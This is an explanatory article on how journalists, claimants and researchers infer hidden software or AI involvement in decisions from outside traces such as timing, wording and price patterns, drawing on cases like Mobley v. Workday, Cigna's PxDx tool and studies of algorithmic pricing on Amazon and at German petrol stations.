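# Inferring Hidden AI Involvement in Decisions from the Outside

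## What outsiders can see and what they try to establish

Public offices, employers and insurers use software at many points in deciding who gets a benefit, a job interview or a payout, and they often do not tell the people affected what the software did. Some of those people try to work it out from when decisions arrive, how the letters read and how outcomes differ between similar cases, as do journalists, researchers and regulators who have no access to the systems. A trace is anything of this kind that an outsider can observe about a decision. As in forensics, the investigator sees an effect that more than one cause could have produced.

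In an invented example, Nadia, a freelancer with irregular income, applies online for housing support at 4:50 on a Tuesday afternoon. At 2:14 the next morning, the benefits office emails her a refusal. The letter, three smoothly written paragraphs, says her circumstances "do not meet the conditions of the scheme". It is signed "Decisions Team" instead of with a person's name, and it does not mention software. Nadia suspects that an AI turned her down.

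### Four questions inside one suspicion

Her suspicion bundles together four questions, and evidence on one of them may have no bearing on the rest.

Outsiders may first try to establish whether a decision was automated, meaning processed without case-by-case human judgement. Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, sets out what meaningful involvement requires. Someone must review the case before the decision takes effect, weigh the relevant data, and have the authority to change the outcome. Occasional spot-checks, designing the system or typing in the data are not enough. But when software applies a simple rule that a person fixed in advance,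 as a payment terminal does when it rejects a type of card the shop has chosen not to accept, the ICO treats that person as having made the decision. A savings limit that refuses Nadia without anyone looking at her claim is automation in the ordinary sense, but it may therefore fall outside the legal category.

Automated decisions need not involve AI or complex algorithms, as ICO's *What is ADM?* points out. For detection, the useful distinction is between systems whose behaviour developers trained from data and systems that follow fixed rules people wrote. Legal definitions do not match this distinction exactly. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude software that only executes rules written by people. But they include some expert systems, such as early medical diagnosis programs that reasoned from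 knowledge doctors had encoded, and they exclude learned predictors that do no better than a basic statistical rule. So an office could truthfully deny using "AI" under one definition while using it under another.

Even if Nadia establishes that a learned system was involved, she still does not know which one, and a single authority may run several. *HMRC's plans for AI* (Cattell, 2025) reports that HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, described four kinds at a 2025 conference: machine learning to spot anomalies, deep learning to produce risk scores, generative AI to summarise calls, and "agentic" AI to manage cases. A taxpayer told only that HMRC "uses AI" would not know which of these, if any, was used on their file. It also matters which system was involved because many organisations can use the same product. *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*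 (Montgomery, 2026) describes the case of Derek Mobley, who applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screen applicants through software from the vendor Workday and was rejected every time. In June 2026 a federal judge allowed his discrimination claims against Workday to go ahead.

Finally, outsiders try to establish the system's role, since it may have decided, recommended or only drafted the letter. The European Commission sorts the outputs of AI systems into predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, and adds that a recommendation becomes a decision once it takes effect automatically. Workday says that its software evaluates qualifications and the employer chooses. Montgomery replies that reviewers see a recommendation after the system has formed it, often with little practical scope to refuse, and that the record then logs their approval as a human decision. This distinction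 can matter when reading official statements. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a written answer from October 2026, the Department for Work and Pensions stated that it does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The word "directly" leaves room for an indirect role, such as a model that ranks claims for an official who then makes the referral, but the answer is not evidence that a model plays one.

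Forensic scientists have long dealt with this kind of confusion. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic Science Activities* (2026), guidance for expert witnesses in England and Wales, treats where a material came from and what somebody did as separate questions, and warns that confusing them can produce misleading evidence. In Nadia's case, proof that a large language model (an AI system trained on text to read and write language) wrote the three smooth paragraphs would establish where the wording came from, but an official might still have read her claim, refused it and asked a chatbot to word the refusal.

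### Four explanations for the same letter

An outsider who wants to know how the office reached its decision has to distinguish between four rival explanations, all of which are consistent with an email sent at 2:14 a.m.

1. A person judged the case. An officer on the evening shift read Nadia's claim at seven o'clock and refused it, and the office's mail system sent the day's letters overnight.
2. Fixed rules or bulk processing did it. A nightly job compared her declared savings with a limit and issued a standard refusal.
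3. An AI system decided. A model trained on past claims scored hers as probably ineligible, and the refusal went out with nobody looking.
4. An AI system proposed and a person signed off. The model marked her claim for refusal, and an officer approved it along with sixty others before going home.

Who drafted the letter is a separate matter, since a language model could have written it under any of the four.

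Outsiders have the most difficulty distinguishing an AI decision from an AI proposal with human sign-off. Sign-off here means formal approval, whether or not the person examined the case. If the officer opened Nadia's file and considered it, a person made the decision with advice from AI. If the officer clicked "approve all", the law may treat the refusal as solely automated, yet the office can still truthfully report that a person approved it. ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

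Distinguishing fixed rules from an AI system is a different problem. Both can work at any hour, handle thousands of claims and give the same answer twice, so evidence that rules out a human may not help to tell them apart.

### Watching and testing

Evidence about these explanations comes in two forms. Passive evidence consists of traces that the outsider collects without changing what the decision-maker receives. Examples are Nadia's email, with its time stamp and wording, and a folder of 400 refusals that a welfare charity has gathered from its clients. Passive evidence takes little effort to collect, even long after the event, but the outsider cannot choose the cases. People tend to bring letters to a charity when something has gone wrong, so the folder will contain few approvals. If two claimants received different answers, their claims probably differed in many ways.

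In an active test, the outsider designs or alters the input and watches the response. Nadia might send the same claim again and compare the two answers. A researcher might submit two claims that match in everything except one detail. In *Using Algorithm Audits to Understand AI*, Metaxa presents such input and output testing as a powerful way to understand systems from the outside in. The method suits auditors, including regulators, who have no more access than an ordinary user. *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (2022) reduces the procedure to writing code that sends requests to the target system, collecting the answers, and publishing an analysis. By contrast, a code audit, one of the six methods the Ada Lovelace Institute lists for online platforms, requires direct access to the codebase.

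Active tests let researchers control what differs between cases, which makes the results much easier to interpret, but they are often unavailable. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) gives the example of child welfare tools that a social worker operates inside an agency, which outsiders cannot query at will. Benefits claims are closer to that situation than to a search engine. Nadia can apply again, but she cannot apply 500 times, and a researcher who invents a claimant and payslips may be accused of fraud. The test may also change what it is meant to measure, because a claim that looks unusual may be sent to a human officer for that reason.

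### One decision or many

A finding that an AI system refused Nadia's claim is about one decision, while a finding that an AI system refused about 30% of the claims an office handled in March is about a population of decisions. The population finding can be well supported even if nobody can identify a single one of those refusals. A claimant who appeals usually needs the single-case finding. A journalist or regulator who wants to know whether an office has automated its work without announcing it needs only the population finding, which is easier to establish because errors that would invalidate a conclusion about one case can average out, or be corrected for, over thousands.

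It takes care to draw conclusions about a single decision from the overall rate of AI use, or the reverse. If 30% of March refusals came from an AI system, and nothing else is known about Nadia's letter, the probability that hers did is 30%, which would not win an appeal. Conversely, one proven case shows that the office has used AI at least once, but gives almost no information about how often.

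### How much a trace proves

Suppose a trace, such as a stock phrase combined with an overnight time stamp, appears in 90% of an AI system's decisions and in 5% of all other decisions. The 5% is the false positive rate, the share of cases without AI that the method would wrongly flag. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 5, so the trace is 18 times as likely in an AI system's decision as in any other.

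Nadia's letter shows the trace, but the probability that it came from an AI system also depends on the base rate, meaning how common AI decisions are among decisions of this kind. Suppose 10% of 1,000 decisions come from an AI system, and the trace appears in 90 of those 100 and in 45 of the other 900. Then 135 decisions show the trace, and only about 67% of them are AI decisions. With a different base rate, the same trace can lead to a quite different conclusion.

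| Share of decisions made by AI | AI decisions with the trace | Other decisions with the trace | Probability of AI, given the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 of 10 | about 50 of 990 | about 15% |
| 10% | 90 of 100 | 45 of 900 | about 67% |
| 50% | 450 of 500 | 25 of 500 | about 95% |

The calculation is shorter in odds. At a base rate of 10%, the odds that AI made the decision are 1 to 9. For a letter with the trace, multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 18 gives 18 to 9, or 2 to 1, a probability of two thirds. At the same base rate, a missing trace lowers the probability of an AI decision to about 1% (10 of 865).

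Reading the 5% as the chance that a human or a fixed rule did this is a mistake called the prosecutor's fallacy. In the 10% row, that chance is 33%. The Forensic Science Regulator asks experts to state that a likelihood ratio does not show which proposition is more likely to be true, since that depends on everything else that is known. Other traces are part of what is known, and several can be stronger evidence than one if they do not merely repeat each other.

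The "other" category in the table combines human decisions and fixed rules. Suppose 40 of the 900 other decisions came from fixed rules and 36 of those show the trace, while only nine of the 860 human decisions do. The total is still 45, and the ratio is still 18. But the trace appears in 90% of both AI decisions and fixed-rule decisions, so it cannot distinguish between them. The ratio of 18 comes entirely from the difference between automated and human decisions. In an office where fixed rules handle 200 of the 900 instead of 40, the trace will appear in about 187 of the non-AI decisions. The probability that a traced letter came from an AI system then drops from two thirds to about one third, although neither the AI system nor the human officers have changed their behaviour. A likelihood ratio always compares particular explanations, so the Forensic Science Regulator has experts weigh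 evidence against mutually exclusive propositions, one pair at a time.

### Why outsiders usually lack ground truth

All of these numbers were invented. Real ones would require a set of decisions for which it is independently known whether AI took part, so that someone could count how often the trace appears with and without it. Forensic laboratories can test their experts on samples whose origin the organisers know. When data are limited, the Forensic Science Regulator allows experts to give only an order of magnitude, such as "between ten and a hundred times more probable". When they have only experience to go on, it allows only a verbal statement that says so. Most claims about hidden AI use rest on either limited data or experience alone.

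Outsiders can ask the decision-maker whether it used AI, but getting an answer can take a tribunal order, as *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner* (First-tier Tribunal, 2025) shows. Elsbury runs a business that specialises in tax relief for research and development. Clients and advisers had shown him HMRC letters with American spellings and long dashes, and some of the letters did not fit the facts of the claim. In December 2023 he asked HMRC whether and how its compliance team for this relief used large language models. HMRC first replied that it held the information but would not release it. In September 2024 it told the Information Commissioner that this reply had been incorrect and that it would neither confirm nor deny holding the information. The Commissioner accepted this position, but in August 2025 the tribunal rejected it and ordered HMRC to say whether it held the information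 and, if so, to release it or give grounds for refusing.

According to Ropes & Gray's *When Tax Meets Automation*, the tribunal also found that HMRC's silence reinforced the belief that its officers were using AI. It surely did, but silence is weak evidence that the belief is true. An authority that refuses on principle to discuss its methods will do so whether or not it uses AI, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

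HMRC's eventual answer did not establish the truth either. It said that the team did not use generative AI, which was "not approved for use in generating taxpayer letters". Yet Scottish Financial News' *HMRC accused of 'cover-up' over staff's unauthorised use of AI* reports that advisers maintained individual caseworkers had used such tools on claims in 2023, and that an unnamed source told the Financial Times HMRC had disciplined "a number of people" for using AI in correspondence. HMRC repeated its denial and said that humans open, manage and decide its enquiries. Anonymous accounts are not proof, but both sides could be telling the truth, because HMRC's statement about approval describes policy and Elsbury asked about practice.

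Sometimes the institution has no central record to disclose. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reports from a freedom of information request that the UK Ministry of Defence does not centrally track AI use in its policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify what the tools produce. This case concerns policy papers, but a benefits office that let its staff use chatbots without logging it would also have no central record to check if Nadia asked about her refusal letter.

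Outsiders can judge how strongly a suspicious phrase points to a language model by comparing how often it appears in letters written with and without one. They can estimate the false positive rate from letters the benefits office sent before language models were on the market, provided the office's templates and staff have not changed much since. The rate for the office's present system is harder to estimate, because it requires letters known to have come from that system.

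## Decision times as evidence

People who suspect that a machine was involved in a decision often point first to the time stamp, as Nadia did. Anyone can record it, and an employer or public office can hardly dispute it. The usual argument from speed has four steps, although people tend to state only the first and last.

1. The interval between submission and answer is the longest time anyone can have spent on the case.
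2. No person could have judged the case in that time, or would have been working at that hour.
3. So no person judged it.
4. So an AI system did.

### Testing the steps

The claim about the interval is the safest. An employer that answers 40 seconds after an application arrives has spent at most 40 seconds considering it. But the interval is only an upper limit. Nadia waited nine hours and 24 minutes, and an officer could have spent twenty minutes of that on her claim, ten seconds, or none. The claim also assumes that the decision came after the application. An employer may fill a post on Monday and leave the advertisement online, so that everyone who applies on Tuesday gets an instant refusal that a person decided on the day before, with no particular applicant in mind.

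The speed of a decision and the time of day it was made are separate grounds for ruling out a human decision-maker. Ruling one out on speed requires knowing the shortest time in which a person could have reached that outcome, which may be far less than a careful review would take. For example, a benefits officer who sees savings above the limit on the first screen can refuse a claim in five seconds. An answer within one second therefore rules out a person who opened the file after it arrived, but an answer within ten minutes rules out only a thorough human review, and only in complicated cases.

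The hour a decision arrives is weaker evidence of AI involvement than how quickly it arrives. When it is 1:50 a.m. in New York, it is around midday in Mumbai, and a large employer may have recruiters in both cities. Nadia's 2:14 a.m. email may also just have gone out in an overnight mailing.

Even a very short decision time does not show that no person was involved. Suppose a recruiter selects everyone without a driving licence from a list of 200 applicants and clicks "reject" at 4:10. If one of them applied at 4:09, that person gets an answer within a minute. The recruiter chose the group and pressed the button, but she did not read that application.

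The step from "no person made this decision" to "an AI system made it" fails most often. Many application forms contain knock-out questions, such as whether the applicant has a work permit, and the software rejects anyone who gives an answer the employer has marked as disqualifying. A fixed rule like this is as fast as a trained model, so a short interval is not evidence for one over the other. If fixed rules produce three quarters of an employer's automated rejections, an automated rejection after two seconds has a 25% chance of coming from an AI system, the same as one after two days.

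### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, who sued Workday, applied at 12:55 a.m. for a job as a customer services specialist at Unum and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin wrote that rejection emails in the middle of the night gave rise to "a plausible inference that the decision was automated". She also found it plausible that Workday's algorithms were automatically rejecting Mobley for something other than his qualifications, based on the timing together with the number of rejections and the allegation that Workday had trained its systems on biased data.

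The inference depended more on the time of day than on the speed, since a recruiter can read several CVs in 55 minutes. Retellings have made the speed sound more dramatic. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, describes rejections "often within minutes of applying", but 55 minutes is the only interval that Lin gave to the minute. In a slower example, Hewlett Packard rejected Mobley the month after he applied for a post whose requirements, he says, matched the contract job he was already doing there. He blames Workday's software for that rejection too, but its timing isn't evidence for or against his claim.

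Lin was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she did not decide whether any of this had happened. On such a motion, a US federal judge accepts the complaint's factual allegations as true, reads them in the plaintiff's favour and asks whether they plausibly support the claim. The plaintiff needs "more than a sheer possibility" of unlawful conduct but does not have to meet a "probability requirement". A judge can therefore accept an inference that is less likely than not to be correct, and Lin did not have to compare this one with alternatives such as a knock-out rule or a recruiter abroad. The law firm Cooley notes in *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* that she made no finding on whether using AI in recruitment is lawful.

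Lin inferred only automation from the night-time emails. To argue that AI was involved, Mobley relied on other allegations, including that Workday builds machine learning into tools that make hiring decisions.

Workday gave the rival explanations in a March 2025 brief. Its customers can set the software to reject every applicant who says they are unwilling to relocate, and to send the rejection email immediately or later. According to Workday, this feature has nothing to do with AI, and its AI never decides whom to reject. Customers can also sort applicants into groups and reject a whole group with a mass email.

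By then four more applicants had joined the case, and all four had declared that they were sometimes rejected within hours, or in one case minutes, and outside business hours. Workday objected that none of them had given their own time zone or the employers'. It also quoted their testimony that they had applied for some jobs without meeting the requirements. Some of the rejection emails said that they didn't meet the requirements. A knock-out rule would produce such an email, but an employer could use the same wording for a rejection by an AI system. Workday has an interest in this account, and supported it with a single declaration, four written answers and extracts from the applicants' testimony.

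The applicants also don't say what share of their applications were rejected quickly. One applicant, Sheilah Johnson-Rocha, estimated that she had applied for about 2,000 jobs, mostly through Workday, and "sometimes" could mean five of those or five hundred. By Workday's count, employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period at issue. If only one in 10,000 of those rejections came within minutes because a recruiter happened to reject a group just after the application arrived, 110,000 applications would have received a suspiciously fast rejection with no AI involved.

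In May 2025 Lin allowed the age discrimination claim to go forward as a nationwide collective that other applicants aged 40 and over could join. This preliminary step required a showing close to plausibility, and its immediate effect was to allow notices to go out to possible members. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) limited membership to people whose applications Workday's AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened. It excluded applicants whom the software screened only on criteria the employer had chosen, because Workday's role would then be no different from a spreadsheet's.

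So an applicant eliminated by a knock-out question at 1:50 a.m. is not a member, but one rejected by a recruiter three weeks after applying may be, if the recruiter had seen a "low" rating from Candidate Skills Match, the Workday feature that compares an applicant's skills with the job posting. Sorting applicants by decision speed would therefore tend to misclassify both groups.

Later rulings have dealt with the law and with access to data, and none has tested the timing evidence. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* sums up the March 2026 order as "not much, carry on". In June 2026, Lin allowed claims under California law from applicants outside the state, along with a claim that the software treats things like employment gaps as signs of disability. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) reports that the court refused the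 applicants' request for the data that Workday's customers hold on their applicants. The court found in July 2026 that this data sits in separate, password-protected accounts that Workday's contracts bar the company from freely accessing. After three years of litigation, the applicants still have no general way to check which fast rejections involved the AI features.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to refuse class actions on all the claims and to dissolve the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that for the overwhelming majority of those who joined "there is no evidence" that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. Workday adds that the plaintiffs' own declarations describe rejection or silence both from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed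 features and from nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

That comparison does not show that the features made no difference to who was rejected, or how quickly. Most applications anywhere end in rejection or silence, so both would be expected in each group either way. The counts are more useful because they give a rough base rate. If Workday is right, about 18% of these employers had a disputed feature switched on. If fast night-time rejections are equally common with and without the features, receiving one does not change the 18% probability that the employer had a feature on. If they are three times as common at employers with the features on, that probability rises to about 40%. These percentages describe employers, not individual applications, and they do not cover AI tools from other vendors that an employer may have connected to Workday's platform.

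### Cigna's PxDx

Patients of the US health insurer Cigna could not work out how long its doctors spent on their claims, because they could see only when a claim went in and when the denial came back. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The doctors were using a tool called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, which checks whether the diagnosis on a bill is one for which Cigna covers the treatment. The 1.2-second figure came from Cigna's internal documents.

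The internal figures make the argument from speed strong. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 360,000 seconds, or 100 hours. The average could include a few careful reviews among many instant ones, but the total time limits how many. If a real review takes at least a minute, the doctors could have reviewed at most 6,000 of the claims, or 2%, leaving no time for the other 98%.

Decision counts alone would have supported the same conclusion. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), ProPublica also reported that one doctor denied as many as 60,000 claims in a month. A doctor who worked 160 hours that month and did nothing else would have had 9.6 seconds per claim. Outsiders can do this calculation if they know how many decisions an office makes and how many people it employs, but offices rarely publish both numbers for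 the same task.

Cigna has replied that PxDx is not AI. This is consistent with what is known about the tool, which applies a fixed rule by checking billing codes against a list of accepted diagnoses. The speed of the decisions shows that hardly any of these claims received a doctor's individual judgement, but not that AI decided them.

The first conclusion mattered more in the lawsuit that followed. The patients' health plans required a medical director to decide whether a treatment was necessary, and Cigna argued that it complied because its doctors were the ones using the algorithm. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd rejected that reading of the plans, writing that it would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He allowed some of the plaintiffs to proceed with claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition, and he dismissed the claims for wrongful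 denial of benefits, with permission to amend them. Like Lin, he ruled on whether the claims were plausible, not on what Cigna had done.

Drozd also dismissed three of the six named plaintiffs because, according to Cigna, the algorithm had not evaluated their claims. If Cigna is right, half of the named plaintiffs sued over denials that did not involve PxDx. Six people are too few to estimate an error rate, and lawyers may have recruited some of them. Still, their cases show that a patient can learn little about a particular denial from news that the insurer denies claims in bulk.

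### Platforms that declare their automation

Neither lawsuit has produced a public set of decisions that records both how long each one took and whether software made it. The European Union has such a collection for content moderation. Since September 2023, its Digital Services Act has required large online platforms to submit data on every moderation action they take in the EU to a central database. In *The DSA Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) analysed all 353.12 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days. They compared the platforms' speed and use of automation, and checked the records against the platforms' own transparency reports.

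With records like these, an investigator can measure how strongly a fast decision suggests automation, at least on one platform. Suppose 80% of the removals a platform declares automated happen within a minute of posting, compared with 2% of those it declares human. A removal within a minute then has a likelihood ratio of 40 in favour of automation. The investigator could also look for inconsistent records, such as a supposedly human decision made two seconds after a post went up.

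The total number of decisions does not rule out human review. At one minute per decision, about 7,400 people working eight hours on each of the 100 days could have handled all 353 million, and eight of the world's largest platforms could employ that many moderators between them. The figures for a single platform might rule it out.

The platforms supply both the timing and the statement about automation. Checking them against the companies' own transparency reports can expose inconsistencies, but would not catch a platform that misdescribed its process the same way in both. A delay may also reflect how long a post went unnoticed. If the clock starts at publication, a moderator who removes a three-week-old post ten seconds after the first complaint will seem slow. "Automated" also covers fixed rules, such as blocking an upload that matches a list of banned files, so even accurate records would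 not show which of the fast decisions came from a trained model.

### Live replies and deliberate delays

Someone who chats with an employer's online assistant can time many replies instead of one decision. A person who types 40 words a minute needs three minutes to write a 120-word answer. If it arrives in four seconds, either software wrote it or a person pasted stored text. Stored text can therefore explain a fast reply without AI, as a knock-out rule can explain a fast rejection in hiring.

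Large language models also leave finer timing evidence. They produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and many services stream them to the screen one at a time. The gaps between tokens depend on the model, the computers it runs on and how many other people are using it. An investigator who has recorded known models under similar conditions can try to match the rhythm of an unknown one. Network delays blur the gaps, though, and a change of hardware can make the old recordings useless. A service can also remove the rhythm by showing the text all at once, as with an emailed refusal like Nadia's. Even a successful match would identify only the model that wrote the replies.

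Operators can also slow software down on purpose. Chat software can pause for a few seconds and show a typing indicator. According to Workday, customers using its hiring software choose whether an automatic rejection goes out immediately or later. If an employer waits two days and sends its emails only during office hours, an outsider can't tell from the timing whether the decision came from a knock-out rule, an AI system or a conscientious recruiter.

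Delays of this kind mainly weaken the inference that a slow answer came from a person. Suppose 90% of automated rejections and 5% of human ones arrive within an hour. A slower rejection then cuts the odds of automation to about a tenth of what they were (10% divided by 95%). If employers start delaying half of the fast automated rejections, a slow one cuts the odds only to a little over half (55% divided by 95%). A fast rejection still multiplies the odds of automation by 9, down from 18.

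As applicants learn to read a quick rejection as a sign of AI, employers have more reason to delay rejections. An applicant who compared this year's slower rejections with last year's might then conclude that recruiters had gone back to reading applications, when employers had only set their software to wait longer.

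## Regular patterns across many decisions

An employer can hide how fast its software works by delaying rejections, but it has more trouble hiding a pattern that appears only across hundreds of decisions. Suppose the welfare charity that collected 400 refusals from Nadia's benefits office also collects approvals, and sorts all the decisions by the claimants' declared savings. It finds plenty of approvals at £5,900 and none above £6,000, which reveals a limit that none of the letters mentions.

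Officers applying the limit from a rule book would produce the same sharp cutoff in the series as a program run every night, so the charity has found a rule but still needs a reason to think that software enforces it. Researchers have taken this kind of reasoning furthest in studying prices, because shops have to publish every price they set.

### Amazon sellers that track a rival's price

Independent sellers on Amazon can offer the same product, and outsiders see their prices but not how they set them. In *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace*, Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2016) tried to identify which sellers used software to set prices. They had no ground truth about who did, so they looked for sellers whose prices followed patterns they would expect from a program.

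They collected data in two rounds, on 837 best-selling products in late 2014 and 1,000 in the summer of 2015, for a total of 1,641 different products. For each one, they saved the leading sellers' prices every 25 minutes. They chose that interval after a trial in which they checked five products once a minute for three days. In the trial, 40% of price changes came within a minute of the previous change, but most of these were probably an artefact of how Amazon updates prices, not rapid automated repricing. A new price can take 15 minutes to reach all of Amazon's computers, and until it does, the old one keeps reappearing. The researchers listed products of their own, changed the prices at known times, and found that shoppers could not buy at the outdated price.

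The detection method has four steps.

1. Pick a target that pricing software might follow. The researchers used the lowest price among the other sellers, the second-lowest, and Amazon's own price, after looking at the options in popular repricing tools.
2. Line up a seller's price with the target at every snapshot and calculate Spearman's rank correlation. This ranks the snapshots from cheapest to dearest in each series and compares the two rankings. A seller who always charges 2% more than the cheapest rival scores the maximum of 1, although the two prices are never equal.
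3. Keep the seller if the correlation is at least 0.7 and statistically significant at the 5% level.
4. Drop the seller if its price for that product changed fewer than 20 times, since a handful of matching changes could be a coincidence.

This left 543 sellers, which were 2.4% of all sellers in the data but 38% of those that had changed the price of some product at least 20 times. With a threshold of 10 changes, the method flagged 918 sellers. The researchers preferred 20 as the more conservative choice, but without ground truth nobody can say how many of the additional 375 were using software.

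The choice of unit matters even more than the threshold. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites the study as estimating that algorithms helped to set prices for roughly a third of the top 1,600 products, which fits the 513 products (31%) that had at least one flagged seller. A product counts even if only one of twenty sellers is flagged, so the same data can show 2.4% of sellers flagged and about a third of products affected. With the threshold at 10, the share of products rises to 41%.

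The inference is convincing for the busiest sellers. Chen and colleagues saw some change prices tens or even hundreds of times a day. Snapshots every 25 minutes can record at most 57 changes a day in any one price, so counts in the hundreds must combine several products, but few people would make even tens of changes a day by hand. The inference is much weaker near the threshold of 20 changes. Over the 12 weeks of the first round, that is about one change every four days, which a person could easily manage. Amazon also gave sellers a tool that matched the lowest price once each time they used it. A seller who used it 20 times would probably pass the test, even though a person decided on every change.

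Rank correlation can also mislead because it compares price levels, not the timing of price changes. If two sellers gradually cut their prices through the autumn, their prices will correlate strongly even if neither has ever looked at the other's.

Chen and colleagues also found that the flagged sellers had far more customer feedback than the others and typically offered a product for 30 days rather than 15. This fits the idea that they were professionals with professional tools. But a seller who stays twice as long also has twice as long to reach 20 price changes, so the method would tend to flag long-lived sellers even if none of them used software.

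None of this is evidence of AI. "Match the lowest price" is a fixed rule, and *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) notes that repricing tools still commonly offer such rules. The method may be worse at finding AI systems than at finding fixed rules, because a program that had learned from sales, stock levels and the time of day might follow rivals' prices only loosely, and its correlation could fall below 0.7.

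### Sudden shifts in German petrol prices

A second method compares a business with its own past. It suits German petrol stations because, since 2013, they have had to report every price change in real time to a public transparency unit. According to trade publications, AI pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017, but nobody published a list of the stations that bought it. *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2022) points out that outsiders rarely learn what pricing technology a firm uses.

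Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, therefore looked for structural breaks, points at which a station's behaviour shifts to a new pattern and stays there. They had the prices of every station in the country from January 2016 to December 2018 and tracked three markers at each: how many times a day the price changed, the average size of the changes, and how quickly the station responded to a rival's price change.

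In simplified form, the test takes one station and one marker, such as the number of price changes a day. For each week in a wide window, it calculates an F-statistic, which measures how much better the data fit if the average can differ before and after that week. It then picks the week with the highest F-statistic. For a station that went from six changes a day to ten in June 2017, that week should fall in June 2017.

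One marker can shift for many reasons, such as a new manager or a new competitor nearby, so the researchers counted a station as an adopter of the software only if the best-fitting break weeks for at least two of the three markers fell within four weeks of each other. About 30% of stations met this condition, and most of the breaks came in mid-2017.

Chance could account for part of the 30%, because every marker has a best week even at a station where nothing changed. If the three best weeks fell at random in the 156 weeks of data, two of them would fall within four weeks of each other at about 16% of stations. With the eight-week window used in an earlier version by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), the share would be about 29%. Discarding weak breaks would lower these rates, but they show how much the result depends on the width of the window.

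The dates are better evidence than the total. Random pairs of breaks would be spread fairly evenly over the three years, so only about one in twelve would fall in any particular three months. Chance does not explain why the pairs clustered in the months when the software reached the market.

But the bunching could also come from another change in the same months, or from software that is not AI. Suppose a station starts using a fixed rule that matches the cheapest nearby rival within five minutes. The station will respond faster and change its price more often, probably by smaller amounts. All three markers will break in the same week, although the rule does not learn. Price matching was already familiar in this market, since Shell had introduced a price-matching policy in 2015. That policy began before the data do, so its launch cannot have caused breaks in 2017, but other businesses could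 have automated something similar later.

The researchers later changed their markers, which partly answers this objection. In a 2023 article on the version accepted for publication, two of them, Clark and Ershov, list four: the number of daily price changes, the speed of response to rivals, and how strongly prices react to shocks in the crude oil price and in the local weather. A rule that only matches rivals would react to rain only through rivals' prices, so a break in the weather marker points towards software that uses many kinds of data. But breaks in any two of the four markers are enough to flag a station, so one that only became faster and changed prices more often still counts. This version flagged about 20% of stations instead of 30%, which lowers the estimate by about 1,500 of Germany's roughly 15,000 stations.

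Clark and Ershov call the software AI mainly because its developers describe machine learning in their promotional material and say that most customers let the programs run without human intervention. Clark and Ershov ask competition authorities to take a census of the pricing software that stations use, which would also supply the missing ground truth.

#### What the margins add

The study mainly examined how the software affected competition. In the published version of *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), margins (the gap between retail and wholesale prices) rise only at stations with competitors nearby. In local markets with two or three stations, margins rise only if all of them adopt the software. Because adopting stations may differ from their neighbours in other ways, the researchers used adoption by the station's brand to isolate the software's effect.

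The estimated size of the effect depends on the version.

| Version | Markers | Stations flagged | Margins after adoption | Margins where every local station adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | 3 | about 30% | up 9% | up 38% (two-station markets) |
| 2023 account | 4 | about 20% | up 15% | up almost 40% (two- and three-station markets) |

The notice for a webinar that Ershov gave in July 2024, MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), puts the last figure at 30%.

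The margins indirectly support the detection method. If the test had picked stations at random, they should have earned about the same margins as the others. The difference was large, and it appeared in the markets where economists who study pricing algorithms expected it, so the test probably detects some real change in how stations set prices.

Such patterns don't show that the change was the adoption of AI. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) uses an economic model to show that simple algorithms that respond to rivals' prices can raise prices even when no firm colludes. But Assad and colleagues found that in two-station markets, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, as one would expect if the programs had to learn that undercutting each other is unprofitable.

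*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) raises a difficulty with that reading. In the best-known simulations, pricing programs need about a million steps to learn to keep prices high. German stations change their prices about once an hour, so a million steps would take 114 years. The objection applies to the learning method in those simulations, and the paper uses a more modern one to avoid it. Still, a one-year delay fits some kinds of learning software and not others, and outsiders don't know which kind the stations run.

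Other researchers tend to leave out these doubts when they cite the study. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports that margins rose after both firms in a local market "adopted pricing software". Assad and colleagues inferred adoption from two markers shifting within four weeks and never observed it directly.

### Reconstructing a rule from its results

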